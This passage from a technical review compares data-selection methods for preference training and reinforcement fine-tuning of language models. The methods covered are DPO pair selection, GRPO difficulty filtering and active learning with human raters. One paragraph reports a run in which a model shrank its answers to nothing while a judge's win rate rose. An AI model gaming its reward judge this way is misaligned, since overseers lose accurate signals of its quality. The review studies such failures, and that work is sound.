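Geng and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models and found that a larger gap helps only up to a point. Results improved as the difference between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse, perhaps because DPO lowered the probability of responses that were better than the trained model's own. Double Thompson sampling may have had the same problem.

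The levelling-off need not conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' results, where random pairs already had an average gap of 0.96 and much larger gaps still helped, because the two averages measure different things. Geng and colleagues subtract the smaller model's average score from the larger model's, so pairs in which the smaller model did better count as negative. Melikidze and colleagues always subtract the lower score from the higher, so even two equally good models would show a positive gap.

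### How much the labels contribute

If the quality gap between two responses is obvious in advance, so is the label, which is a problem for a method meant to choose labels well. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs, it agreed with the rule "the larger model wins" in 80.5% of cases, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule. Melikidze and colleagues tested a similar rule that always prefers the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This rule requires no labeling, yet it produced the best language model in their main test, with a gain of 0.137.

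For reward models, however, the label-free rule gained only 0.100, while random selection gained 0.278. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models.

DRTS and DeltaUCB get labels from the judge, but the study has no run that trains on the same pairs using the ensemble's predictions as labels, which would show how much the judge's labels add. The ensemble's networks also take as input the internal state of an existing reward model that had already learned from a large preference dataset. In a new field without such a model, a developer would need more labels before the predicted gaps became reliable.

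### Where the advantage of large gaps shrinks

With DPO, there is good evidence that DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random choice. Over five seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 on average and DeltaUCB 0.101, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both also beat random choice on three other sets of prompts. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice in the main test comes from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also has a higher average on the other three benchmarks.

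The evidence for better reward models is weaker. In the five repeated runs, DRTS gained 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278 in the main test. Their figures in the main table may be higher partly because settings were chosen based on benchmark results.

The training method matters as well. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with IPO and SimPO, two other ways to train directly on preference pairs:

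| Training method | Random | InfoMax | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.016 | +0.127 | +0.120 |
| IPO | +0.123 | −0.264 | +0.158 | +0.126 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.013 | +0.181 | +0.175 |

DRTS's lead over random choice fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.015 with SimPO, no more than the standard deviation between seeds. Switching from DPO to SimPO while still choosing pairs at random improved the result more than keeping DPO and choosing pairs with DRTS. The large-gap rules still reached their best results with fewer pairs, so they could save labels even where the final scores are similar. InfoMax remained far worse than random choice with all three methods.

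The candidates have to include some bad responses for DRTS to gain much. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS's gain fell to 0.017. With the five largest and the five smallest, it was 0.090. A small but varied pool would also reduce the compute needed. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, while the selection loop took only 32. A developer choosing pairs at random can draw the two models first and generate only their responses, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

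### Entropy-based choice in online DPO

Oh and colleagues published their comparison in April 2026. They tested a version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule with newer models and with responses from the current model. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. The experiments covered four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three tasks and several judges, with three seeds each. Besides the win rate over the starting model, the researchers measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are five of the settings:

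| Task, judge and model | Win rate: random | Win rate: rule | Accuracy change: random | Accuracy change: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
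| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma 2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

The rule had the higher win rate in 6 of 12 settings on harmlessness and in 3 of 9 on UltraFeedback. With judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study, random choice had the higher win rate in all six comparisons on these two tasks, by 3 to 19 points.

The drops of more than 9 points in accuracy come from collapses in individual runs. With Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, choosing comparisons at random lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. This would happen if one run out of three lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. In one such collapse, the model's responses shrank from 206 characters to none while its win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. The judge evidently scored empty answers above possibly harmful ones, so the win rate alone would have made this run look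 like a success.

The rule avoided Gemma 2B's collapses on harmlessness with the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may reduce variance in fragile settings. But the same model still collapsed under the rule on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, and with the DeBERTa judge, Llama 3.2 3B collapsed under the rule but not under random choice. Over the 21 settings on these two tasks, large spreads of this kind appear six times with random choice and three times with the rule. This is weak evidence of a protective effect because each setting has only three seeds.

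The rule also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. At typical rental prices, three minutes on one GPU cost less than one human label, so the delay would be acceptable if the rule saved even a few human labels per cycle. It is harder to justify when a judge model supplies labels for less than a cent each.

The evidence here is against one acquisition rule, tested on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The rule does not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so we can infer little about ensembles from these results. Its entropy score sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers. Its second step selects the pairs on which the model's implicit preferences are strongest. Muldrew and colleagues found gains with smaller, older models and at most 768 labels, a setting in which the models had more to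 learn from each label.

### Pairs for the reward model and pairs for the language model

Asghari and colleagues succeeded with uncertain pairs while InfoMax failed, perhaps because the pairs that best teach a reward model are not necessarily the best pairs to train the language model on. This explanation is an inference, since none of the studies set out to test it.

A calculation for a single label supports the idea. If a rater prefers the better response with probability $p$, the label's Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, as shown in the section on theory. At the start of DPO every pair has a gradient weight of one half, so the label pushes the model by one half, in the right direction with probability $p$ and in the wrong direction otherwise. The average push is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Apart from the nudge, the same quantity drives Asghari and colleagues' update.

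| Reward gap | $p$ | Information in the label | Average push on the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

A near-tie can provide a lot of information for training a reward model but almost no direction for training the language model, and the reverse is true of a very large gap. The optimal-design theory behind Zhao and Jun's rules covers only the information provided for the reward model.

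In Asghari and colleagues' algorithm, the rater labels the uncertain pairs, and these labels train the reward model, which then supplies the pairs for training the language model. After every 64 labels, the language model trains on 512 ordered pairs. Only a quarter of these are labelled pairs, and the rest match high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones. In Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments, by contrast, the language model trains on the labelled pairs themselves, so InfoMax's choices directly determine what it trains on.

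Other results fit less well with the idea that uncertain pairs are the best ones for training a reward model. On RewardBench 2, InfoMax's average gain over the four sets of prompts was 0.287, compared with 0.283 for random choice, and on the Tülu 3 prompts it was behind random choice by 0.054. Large-gap pairs gave reward models that were at least as good. Which method does better also depends on the test. Double Thompson sampling beat infomax when Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to find the best of 100 responses, but did worse than InfoMax on RewardBench 2, which has a fixed set of responses.

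A competing explanation is that the responses come from different sources. Asghari and colleagues draw all 16 candidates from the model in training, so even the most uncertain pair consists of responses this model would write. In a pool of 30 models, the most uncertain responses come from weak models that the trained model may never resemble. Selecting by uncertainty could then fail because it picks irrelevant responses, regardless of which model learns from the labels.

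To separate these explanations, an experiment could train one reward model on labeled comparisons chosen by InfoMax and another on labeled comparisons chosen at random, use each to pick high-scoring and low-scoring responses from the same pool, and train a language model with DPO on each set of pairs. If InfoMax's comparisons led to the better language model, the problem would be training directly on the uncertain pairs. Otherwise, the pool would be the more likely cause.

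## Experiments that choose reinforcement-learning tasks by success rate

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer, so training needs neither raters nor a reward model. The model attempts each task several times, and the share of correct attempts measures the task's difficulty for that model. Tasks that the model always or never solves contribute nothing under the usual training method, so there is good reason to skip them. But in the most careful test at equal total compute, skipping them raised scores by less than two points, and only for some models.

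### Groups without a gradient

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each task, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient.

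For a task with success rate $p$, the chance of such a uniform group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | Reward variance, $p(1-p)$ | Uniform group, 8 attempts | Uniform group, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | below 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 85% | 72% |

The figures for success rates of 0.1 and 0.02 are the same as for 0.9 and 0.98.

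In *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a version of GRPO that does not divide by $s$. They prove that the expected squared length of a task's gradient is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Dividing by $s$ weakens the case for choosing tasks near 0.5, because the squared advantages of a mixed group then always add up to $G$. A task with a success rate of 0.7 therefore gives nearly as large a gradient as one at 0.5, and the main concern is to avoid groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail.

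In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue for a target success rate of one half, based on how far training could move the model. They state that, for a task with success rate $p$, the divergence between the starting model and the best model under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. This is only an approximation for large $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact divergence at $p = 0.5$ is 4.3, far below the stated minimum of 12.5, and it rises to 6.7 at $p = 0.1$. Hard tasks that the model sometimes solves leave more room for improvement, so this theory does not establish that one half is the best target.

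### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete recipe for training a reasoning model, including a filter called dynamic sampling. At each step, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each problem. The filter discards problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and draws new ones until the batch has 512 problems with mixed results. Adding this filter, the last of five changes to GRPO, raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%, a gain of between two and three of its 30 problems. The paper reports no repeated training runs.

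The filter can reduce training steps without reducing the total number of attempts. If half the groups are uniform, filling the batch takes 16,384 attempts instead of 8,192, so the filter saves attempts only if it cuts steps by more than half. Yu and colleagues report that training still took less time overall. A few very long answers take up most of the generation time, so extra attempts that run alongside them add little delay.

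*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports that dynamic sampling with groups of 8 improved the training objective but not accuracy. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes the filter discard most hard tasks, and proposes adapting the number of attempts to the task. At a success rate of 0.02, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15% with 8 attempts and 73% with 64.

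### A band around one half

Bae and colleagues tested stricter filters, which keep a group only if its share of correct attempts falls within a set range. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 16 attempts per problem and refilled each batch to a fixed size. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Groups kept | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3 | 39.9 |
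| 0.3 to 0.7 correct | **30.1** | **41.8** |
| 0.4 to 0.6 correct | 29.9 | not run |
| All except all-wrong groups | 24.9 | not run |
| All except all-correct groups | 24.2 | not run |

The two bands around one half gave the best results, but the last two rows suggest considerable noise. Dropping only the all-wrong groups lowered the score by 1.4 points, although it should do no harm, since those groups give no gradient for correctness and other groups replace them. The drop may have occurred because the training also rewarded format and language, which can differ within an all-wrong group. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since solving one more or one fewer AIME problem changes the five-test average by 0.7 points.

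Training on problems with success rates from 0.4 to 0.6 passed the best validation score of unfiltered training in fewer than half the steps, but it took longer overall because filling each batch required many more attempts. Filtering the problems once, before training, gave scores of only 26.3 to 28.4, probably because a model's success rates change as it learns.

Bae and colleagues cite two earlier systems with similar rules. PRIME filters problems by the current model's success rate, and the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 was trained on progressively harder problems.

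### Predicting success rates instead of measuring them

Sun and colleagues' method avoids generating attempts that would then be discarded. Every second training step, it measures the model's success rates on 256 random reference questions. It predicts the rates for the remaining questions from their similarity to these, then favours questions with a predicted rate near one half. The predicted and measured rates had correlations of 0.70 to 0.78. A second technique, replay, fills half of each batch with recent attempts and corrects for how the model has changed since they were generated.

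These two techniques affect the number of attempts in opposite ways:

| Method | New attempts for training, per step | Attempts at reference questions, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 4,096 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Selection only | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Selection and replay | 2,048 | 1,024 | 3,072 |

The final row has 25% fewer attempts than the first. Generation takes about half of each step's time, so this reduction is consistent with the measured time saving of 11% to 13% per step.

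Across six combinations of model and dataset, the full method matched GRPO's final score in 13% to 57% fewer steps and 23% to 62% less time. Selection alone would reduce the number of attempts only if it cut steps by more than 20%. In two of the six settings, steps fell by only 13% and 17%, so most of the benefit there came from replay.

Choosing tasks to match the model's current ability is different from presenting them in a fixed order. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a controlled study of logical reasoning, both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training did worse overall than a uniform mixture. By contrast, *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing mastered questions with harder ones during training, using 13,100 questions per epoch, beat random selection with 100,000.

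### The hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend training on the hardest tasks rather than those with success rates near one half. They estimated each problem's success rate from 5 or 10 attempts by the starting model, then trained on subsets containing 10% of the problems, with the same number of updates for each subset. They used GSM8K and a dataset in which the model must track objects as people swap them. The table shows accuracy gains in points.

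| Dataset and model | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | **34.2** |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | **39.4** |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | **37.3** |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | **40.3** |
| Objects, Qwen3 4B | 0.8 | −1.6 | **13.6** |
| Objects, Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 12.5 | **22.4** |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | **32.8** |

Training on the hardest problems beat training on random ones in all seven comparisons, but on GSM8K by only 1 to 5 points. The paper emphasises the gap of up to 31 points between the hardest and easiest problems, which mostly shows that the easiest are a poor choice. The large gains on the object task come from training on about 12 problems. The paper also claims that only the hardest subset helps on the much harder AIME 2025, but this depends on one question out of 15.

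This result is compatible with a preference for success rates near one half. GSM8K is easy for these models, so even its hardest tenth includes many problems that they sometimes solve. With Qwen3 4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest subset had a mixed group, compared with 19% on the random subset. On harder data, the most difficult problems can be useless. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems the model could solve within a limited number of attempts helped more than those it kept failing. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) proposes keeping the failed problems and having a teacher model guide the attempts.

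Pikus and colleagues present their rule as a way to spend an annotation budget, but measuring a success rate requires the correct answer to every candidate problem. A developer who must buy those answers would have to pay for the whole pool before selecting any problems. The rule also doesn't clearly save compute. Estimating difficulty on GSM8K took about 37,000 attempts, while 1,000 training updates on one problem each would take 8,000 attempts, at eight attempts per update.

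### Tests at equal total compute

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including tokens from discarded attempts. They trained six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and wrote down their main hypotheses before each study. Their filter draws 24 candidate problems per step and predicts the success rate of each from the model's internal state, which takes one forward pass over the prompt. The model then trains on the 6 problems with predicted rates closest to one half and 2 others chosen at random.

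The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3 0.6B (54 seeds) and by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B (60 seeds). At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing 8 of the same 24 candidates at random did not produce these gains. The filter had no significant effect on the standard problem set for the other four models. Dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary GRPO because the discarded groups used up part of the budget.

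At the standard learning rate, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, including those where accuracy did not improve, so fewer wasted groups do not explain where it helped. It helped mainly where the candidates' average predicted success rate was below one half, so choosing problems near one half meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the outcomes of five of six further tests. When Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at a success rate of 0.25 instead, the gain disappeared for both models, which is evidence against preferring the hardest tasks in general.

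The gain also came mostly from faster learning. The filter reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but in a run of Qwen3 0.6B with twice the budget, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. For the same model, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO worked just as well as the filter, so developers should tune the learning rate before building a filter.

These experiments limited answers to 768 tokens, while the DAPO recipe used a much larger model and allowed over 20,000, so the compute trade-off could differ there. The benefit of selection also depends on the problem set. *CircuitLens* (2026) selected problems by a score based on the model's internal circuits and beat random selection by up to 2.9 points on a diverse set, but found no detectable effect on a narrow one.

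### When correct answers cost money

Checking a model's answer requires a correct answer to compare it with, which an expert may have to supply. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied which questions to get correct answers for. For the remaining questions, training rewards attempts that agree with the model's most common answer. Using this majority vote for every question improved performance at first, but performance then collapsed because training reinforced wrong answers and the votes became less accurate.

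Uncertainty is a poor guide to which votes need correcting. Wang and colleagues measure the harm of a vote by the distance between the advantages it produces and the advantages that the correct answer would produce. In these examples with eight attempts, all the wrong attempts agree with one another:

| Correct attempts | Majority vote | Entropy of the answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 0.66 | 0 |
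| 3 | wrong | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| 0 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same entropy, though only the second needs correcting. In the third case, the model is more confident, but the vote is just as harmful. In the last case, all the attempts agree, so training on the vote has no effect.

The developer can't compute the distance before buying the answer, so the CARE method predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether each vote is right, and training keeps the most reliable votes. A second classifier picks the most harmful of the remaining votes, and the developer buys the answers for those. Training skips the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests when the developer buys 20% of the answers.

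| Model | Votes only | Random 20% | Highest entropy | CARE | All answers bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | **25.7** | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | **37.1** | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | **43.6** | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy did no better than choosing at random for two of the three models. CARE clearly beat both, but part of its advantage comes from discarding unreliable votes rather than acquiring better answers. The random and entropy methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the acquired answers. The choice of answers still matters, because CARE did worse when it acquired answers at random from the questions with unreliable votes.

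### Success rates and rater agreement

The case for weighting or selecting examples is stronger in reinforcement learning than in instruction tuning, because a group of answers that all get the same reward gives exactly zero gradient, while an instruction example with a low loss still teaches the model a little. A checker also measures difficulty more directly than loss does, and a problem with a wrong answer key usually gets filtered out because the model almost never produces the listed answer. Scoring also takes little compute relative to training. Singh and colleagues' filter processes each prompt once, whereas training on a prompt requires generating eight full answers.

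These results do not carry over directly to subjective preferences. A success rate of one half means that the model's answers vary while the correct answer stays the same, so training can raise the rate towards 1. If raters split evenly between two responses, the variation comes from the raters, and a better model cannot remove it.

The zero-gradient argument also fails when a reward model scores the attempts, because its scores almost never tie. GRPO gives two attempts with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 advantages of −1 and 1, the same as it gives two attempts with scores of 0 and 5. A meaningless difference in scores can therefore produce as large an update as a meaningful one. Filtering by preference variance would remove groups with nearly equal scores, but it cannot show whether raters would agree with the reward model.

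## Evidence from human raters and published training pipelines

Active learning could save the most money when people supply the labels. The main controlled tests on human preference labels date from 2022 and 2024 and use older models. In these tests, choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone did no better than random choice on ordinary test data, while a rule that also favoured varied prompts needed about a third fewer labels. Published training pipelines provide weaker evidence, because their developers seldom compare a selection rule with random choice.

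### Choosing video clips by disagreement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. An ensemble of three reward models predicted their choices. The method drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions varied most.

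The researchers compared this rule with choosing pairs at random, using labels from each task's true score rather than from people. Each robot task had 700 labels and each Atari game had 5,500. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, though Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count an improvement on about three quarters of the tasks. The true score gives the same answer every time, so the ensemble's disagreement could not reflect noise in the labels. Human labels were less reliable. On most of the games, they did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

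The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour, such as playing Pong to avoid losing points but not to score. Asghari and colleagues address the same problem in language models with online updating.

Later experiments on simulated control tasks also found gains of varying size. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), when the ensemble started with 50 random labels, choosing by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 on one task, against 34.2 for random choice. The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 starting labels. *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from choosing uncertain clips, and found that the amount of behaviour each clip covers matters much more.

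### Uncertainty on human preference labels

Gleave and Irving tested active learning on language, using 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The labels already existed, but the algorithm had access only to those it selected. It repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it ranked highest, until it had 4,096 labels.

None of the three selection rules tested significantly beat random choice over five seeds. One rule picked the comparison whose prediction was closest to even, another picked the one on which an ensemble disagreed most, and the third used Thompson sampling. However, the test had little room to show a gain, because a reward model of the same size (417 million parameters) matched the human label in only 61.8% of cases after training on the full dataset, compared with 50% for random guessing.

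To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, the researchers trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from the oracle's probabilities. Because they knew these probabilities exactly, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison and check whether it was larger where the ensemble's members disagreed more.

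The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. If both quantities were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the comparison with more disagreement also had the larger error in about 62% of pairs of comparisons, which is better than chance but a poor guide for spending a labelling budget.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. For the rule based on a single prediction, they suggest instead that aleatoric uncertainty varies so much between comparisons that it can obscure epistemic uncertainty. They also point out that generating new pairs of summaries might give active learning more informative comparisons than an existing dataset contains.

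### Adding variety to uncertainty

Using the same Reddit data, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found another problem in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their algorithm selected comparisons in batches and updated the reward model only after each batch. When the ensemble's predictions disagreed on one comparison, they usually disagreed on similar ones too, so selecting by disagreement produced several labels that taught the model much the same thing. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

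Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety and picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,H(X \cup \{x\}).$$

Here $U$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the two responses, $X$ is the set of prompts chosen so far, and $H$ estimates how widely the prompts would be spread after adding $x$. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm computes the spread from a language model's internal representation of each prompt, so it can update the spread within a batch without new labels.

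| Test set and language model | Disagreement alone, against random | Labels saved by BAL-PM, against random |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 7 billion parameters | no benefit | 33% |
| Reddit, 70 billion | no benefit | 32% |
| Reddit, 140 billion | no benefit | 31% |
| News, 7 billion | some benefit | 68% |

The 68% saving comes from testing the reward model on 2,284 news comparisons, not from a second labelling experiment. The algorithm selected only Reddit comparisons for training, so the news text was unfamiliar to the model. A varied training set should help most on unfamiliar text.

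Part of the 33% saving may come from the structure of the dataset, which has about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven comparisons per prompt on average. If the comparisons are spread evenly across prompts, a random sample of 8,000 covers only about 6,300 prompts. A developer who collects new labels can avoid this repetition by using each prompt once, as most of the experiments with simulated raters did. A random baseline with one comparison per prompt would show how much of the saving remains. Melo and colleagues found that both terms of the formula contributed, so avoiding repeated prompts is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

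They measured success by how well the reward model predicted human labels and did not train a language model with it. The results with simulated raters suggest that better predictions may not produce a better language model.

### Comparing uncertainty estimates

If poor uncertainty estimates caused these weak results, better ones might help. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters, random deletion of parts of a DPO-trained model's internal state, and a Bayesian version of a linear output layer. Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards. The paper counts a reward model as confident about a pair of responses if their ranges do not overlap.

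The main score rewards confidence on correctly ranked pairs and penalises it on wrongly ranked ones:

$$S = \frac{c}{a+0.2(1-a)} - \frac{w}{(1-a)+0.2a}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $c$ is the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and $w$ is the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. Suppose two reward models both rank 80% of pairs correctly and are confident about 54% of all pairs. One makes confident errors on only 4% of all pairs and scores 0.48. The other's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so it makes confident errors on about 11% of all pairs and scores 0.21.

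No method was consistently best across three training datasets and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs to score responses.

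This makes the finding less useful for saving labels, because a developer who starts with such a model may need few new labels anyway. *RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates but does not use them to choose comparisons, so it does not show whether estimates that score well reduce the number of labels needed.

### When a close comparison is aleatoric

Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between human raters at 60% to 75%. This average does not show which comparisons are close. If all comparisons were alike, 60% agreement would mean that raters split about 72 to 28 on each. The average would also be 60% if raters were unanimous on a fifth of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest. In the second case, selecting comparisons with predicted preferences near 50% would spend most of the budget on pairs where raters are equally likely to choose either response.

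A developer can distinguish these cases by collecting several labels for each comparison. If raters are evenly split on a comparison, five of them will all agree only about 6% of the time. Repeated labels on a few hundred comparisons would therefore give the developer a good idea of how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric before paying for thousands.

Disagreement among raters can also come from unclear instructions. *On Detecting Policy-Related Political Ads* (2023) studied advertisements from the 2022 French election. Two experts independently assigned 431 ads to one or more policy categories. An ad about solar power, for example, could belong under both energy and environment. The experts disagreed on 10% of the ads. After discussing these ads and rereading the instructions, they agreed on at least one category for each. Agreement was much higher on ads with one or two categories than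 on those with more.

Clearer rules settled these cases, which more votes under the same instructions would not have done. A developer can therefore reduce some uncertainty that looks aleatoric by changing the question or giving raters more information. Some preference pairs will remain close even then, such as two good poems that differ only in style. For these, the developer should aim to have the model learn how raters split instead of forcing a winner.

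### Google's advertising classifiers

The most striking recent claim for active learning with human labels comes from Google's advertising division. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they trained language models to recognise ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. The process has four steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads from a written description of the rule.
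2. An algorithm groups the ads labelled as clickbait and those labelled as harmless into separate sets of clusters.
3. Where two clusters with different labels overlap, the algorithm finds neighbouring ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If the budget is tight, it favours pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. The model trains on some of the expert labels, the researchers test it on the others, and the process repeats.

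The method combines uncertainty with coverage. The researchers compared it with ordinary training on about 100,000 crowd-labelled ads. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

| Task and model | About 100,000 crowd-labelled ads | 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads |
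|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier task, 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably and the smaller one did about as well as before, even though these experiments cut the number of training labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production systems, for which the article gives no detailed results.

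The cut saves money even though experts cost more than crowd raters. On the easier task, a pair of experts rated each of about 650 ads for training and testing, which made about 1,300 ratings. These would cost as much as 100,000 crowd ratings only if each expert rating cost about 77 times as much as a crowd rating.

It is much less clear how much the choice of ads contributed, because the training sets also differed in who labelled them and in their mixture of ads. Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 and 0.41. If 40% of the ads break the rule and both groups flag that share, the experts agreed with one another on 91% and 89% of the ads, and the crowd agreed with the experts on 80% and 72%. About 40% of the ads in the expert-labelled sets broke the rule, compared with about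 5% in the crowd-labelled sets.

Krause and Chang do not report the obvious baseline, a random sample labelled by experts. Fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would include fewer than five examples of it, and beating that baseline would show only that a classifier needs examples of both classes. A better baseline would draw ads at random from those the first model labelled as clickbait and those it labelled as harmless, then match the final share of violations.

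The researchers measured the crowd's accuracy using crowd labels for the ads that the experts rated. Training on those crowd labels would have shown directly what the experts added. The expert-labelled test ads also came from the same selection process, so the results may not reflect performance on ordinary traffic.

The benefits of choosing ads well and labelling them well probably depend on each other. Krause and Chang say that they need expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, which suggests that choosing boundary cases is not enough. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory explains why, since a poor labeller makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. But having expensive experts label thousands of obvious cases would waste their time. It may therefore be impossible to divide the gain neatly between ad selection and label quality.

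### Better labels for reward models

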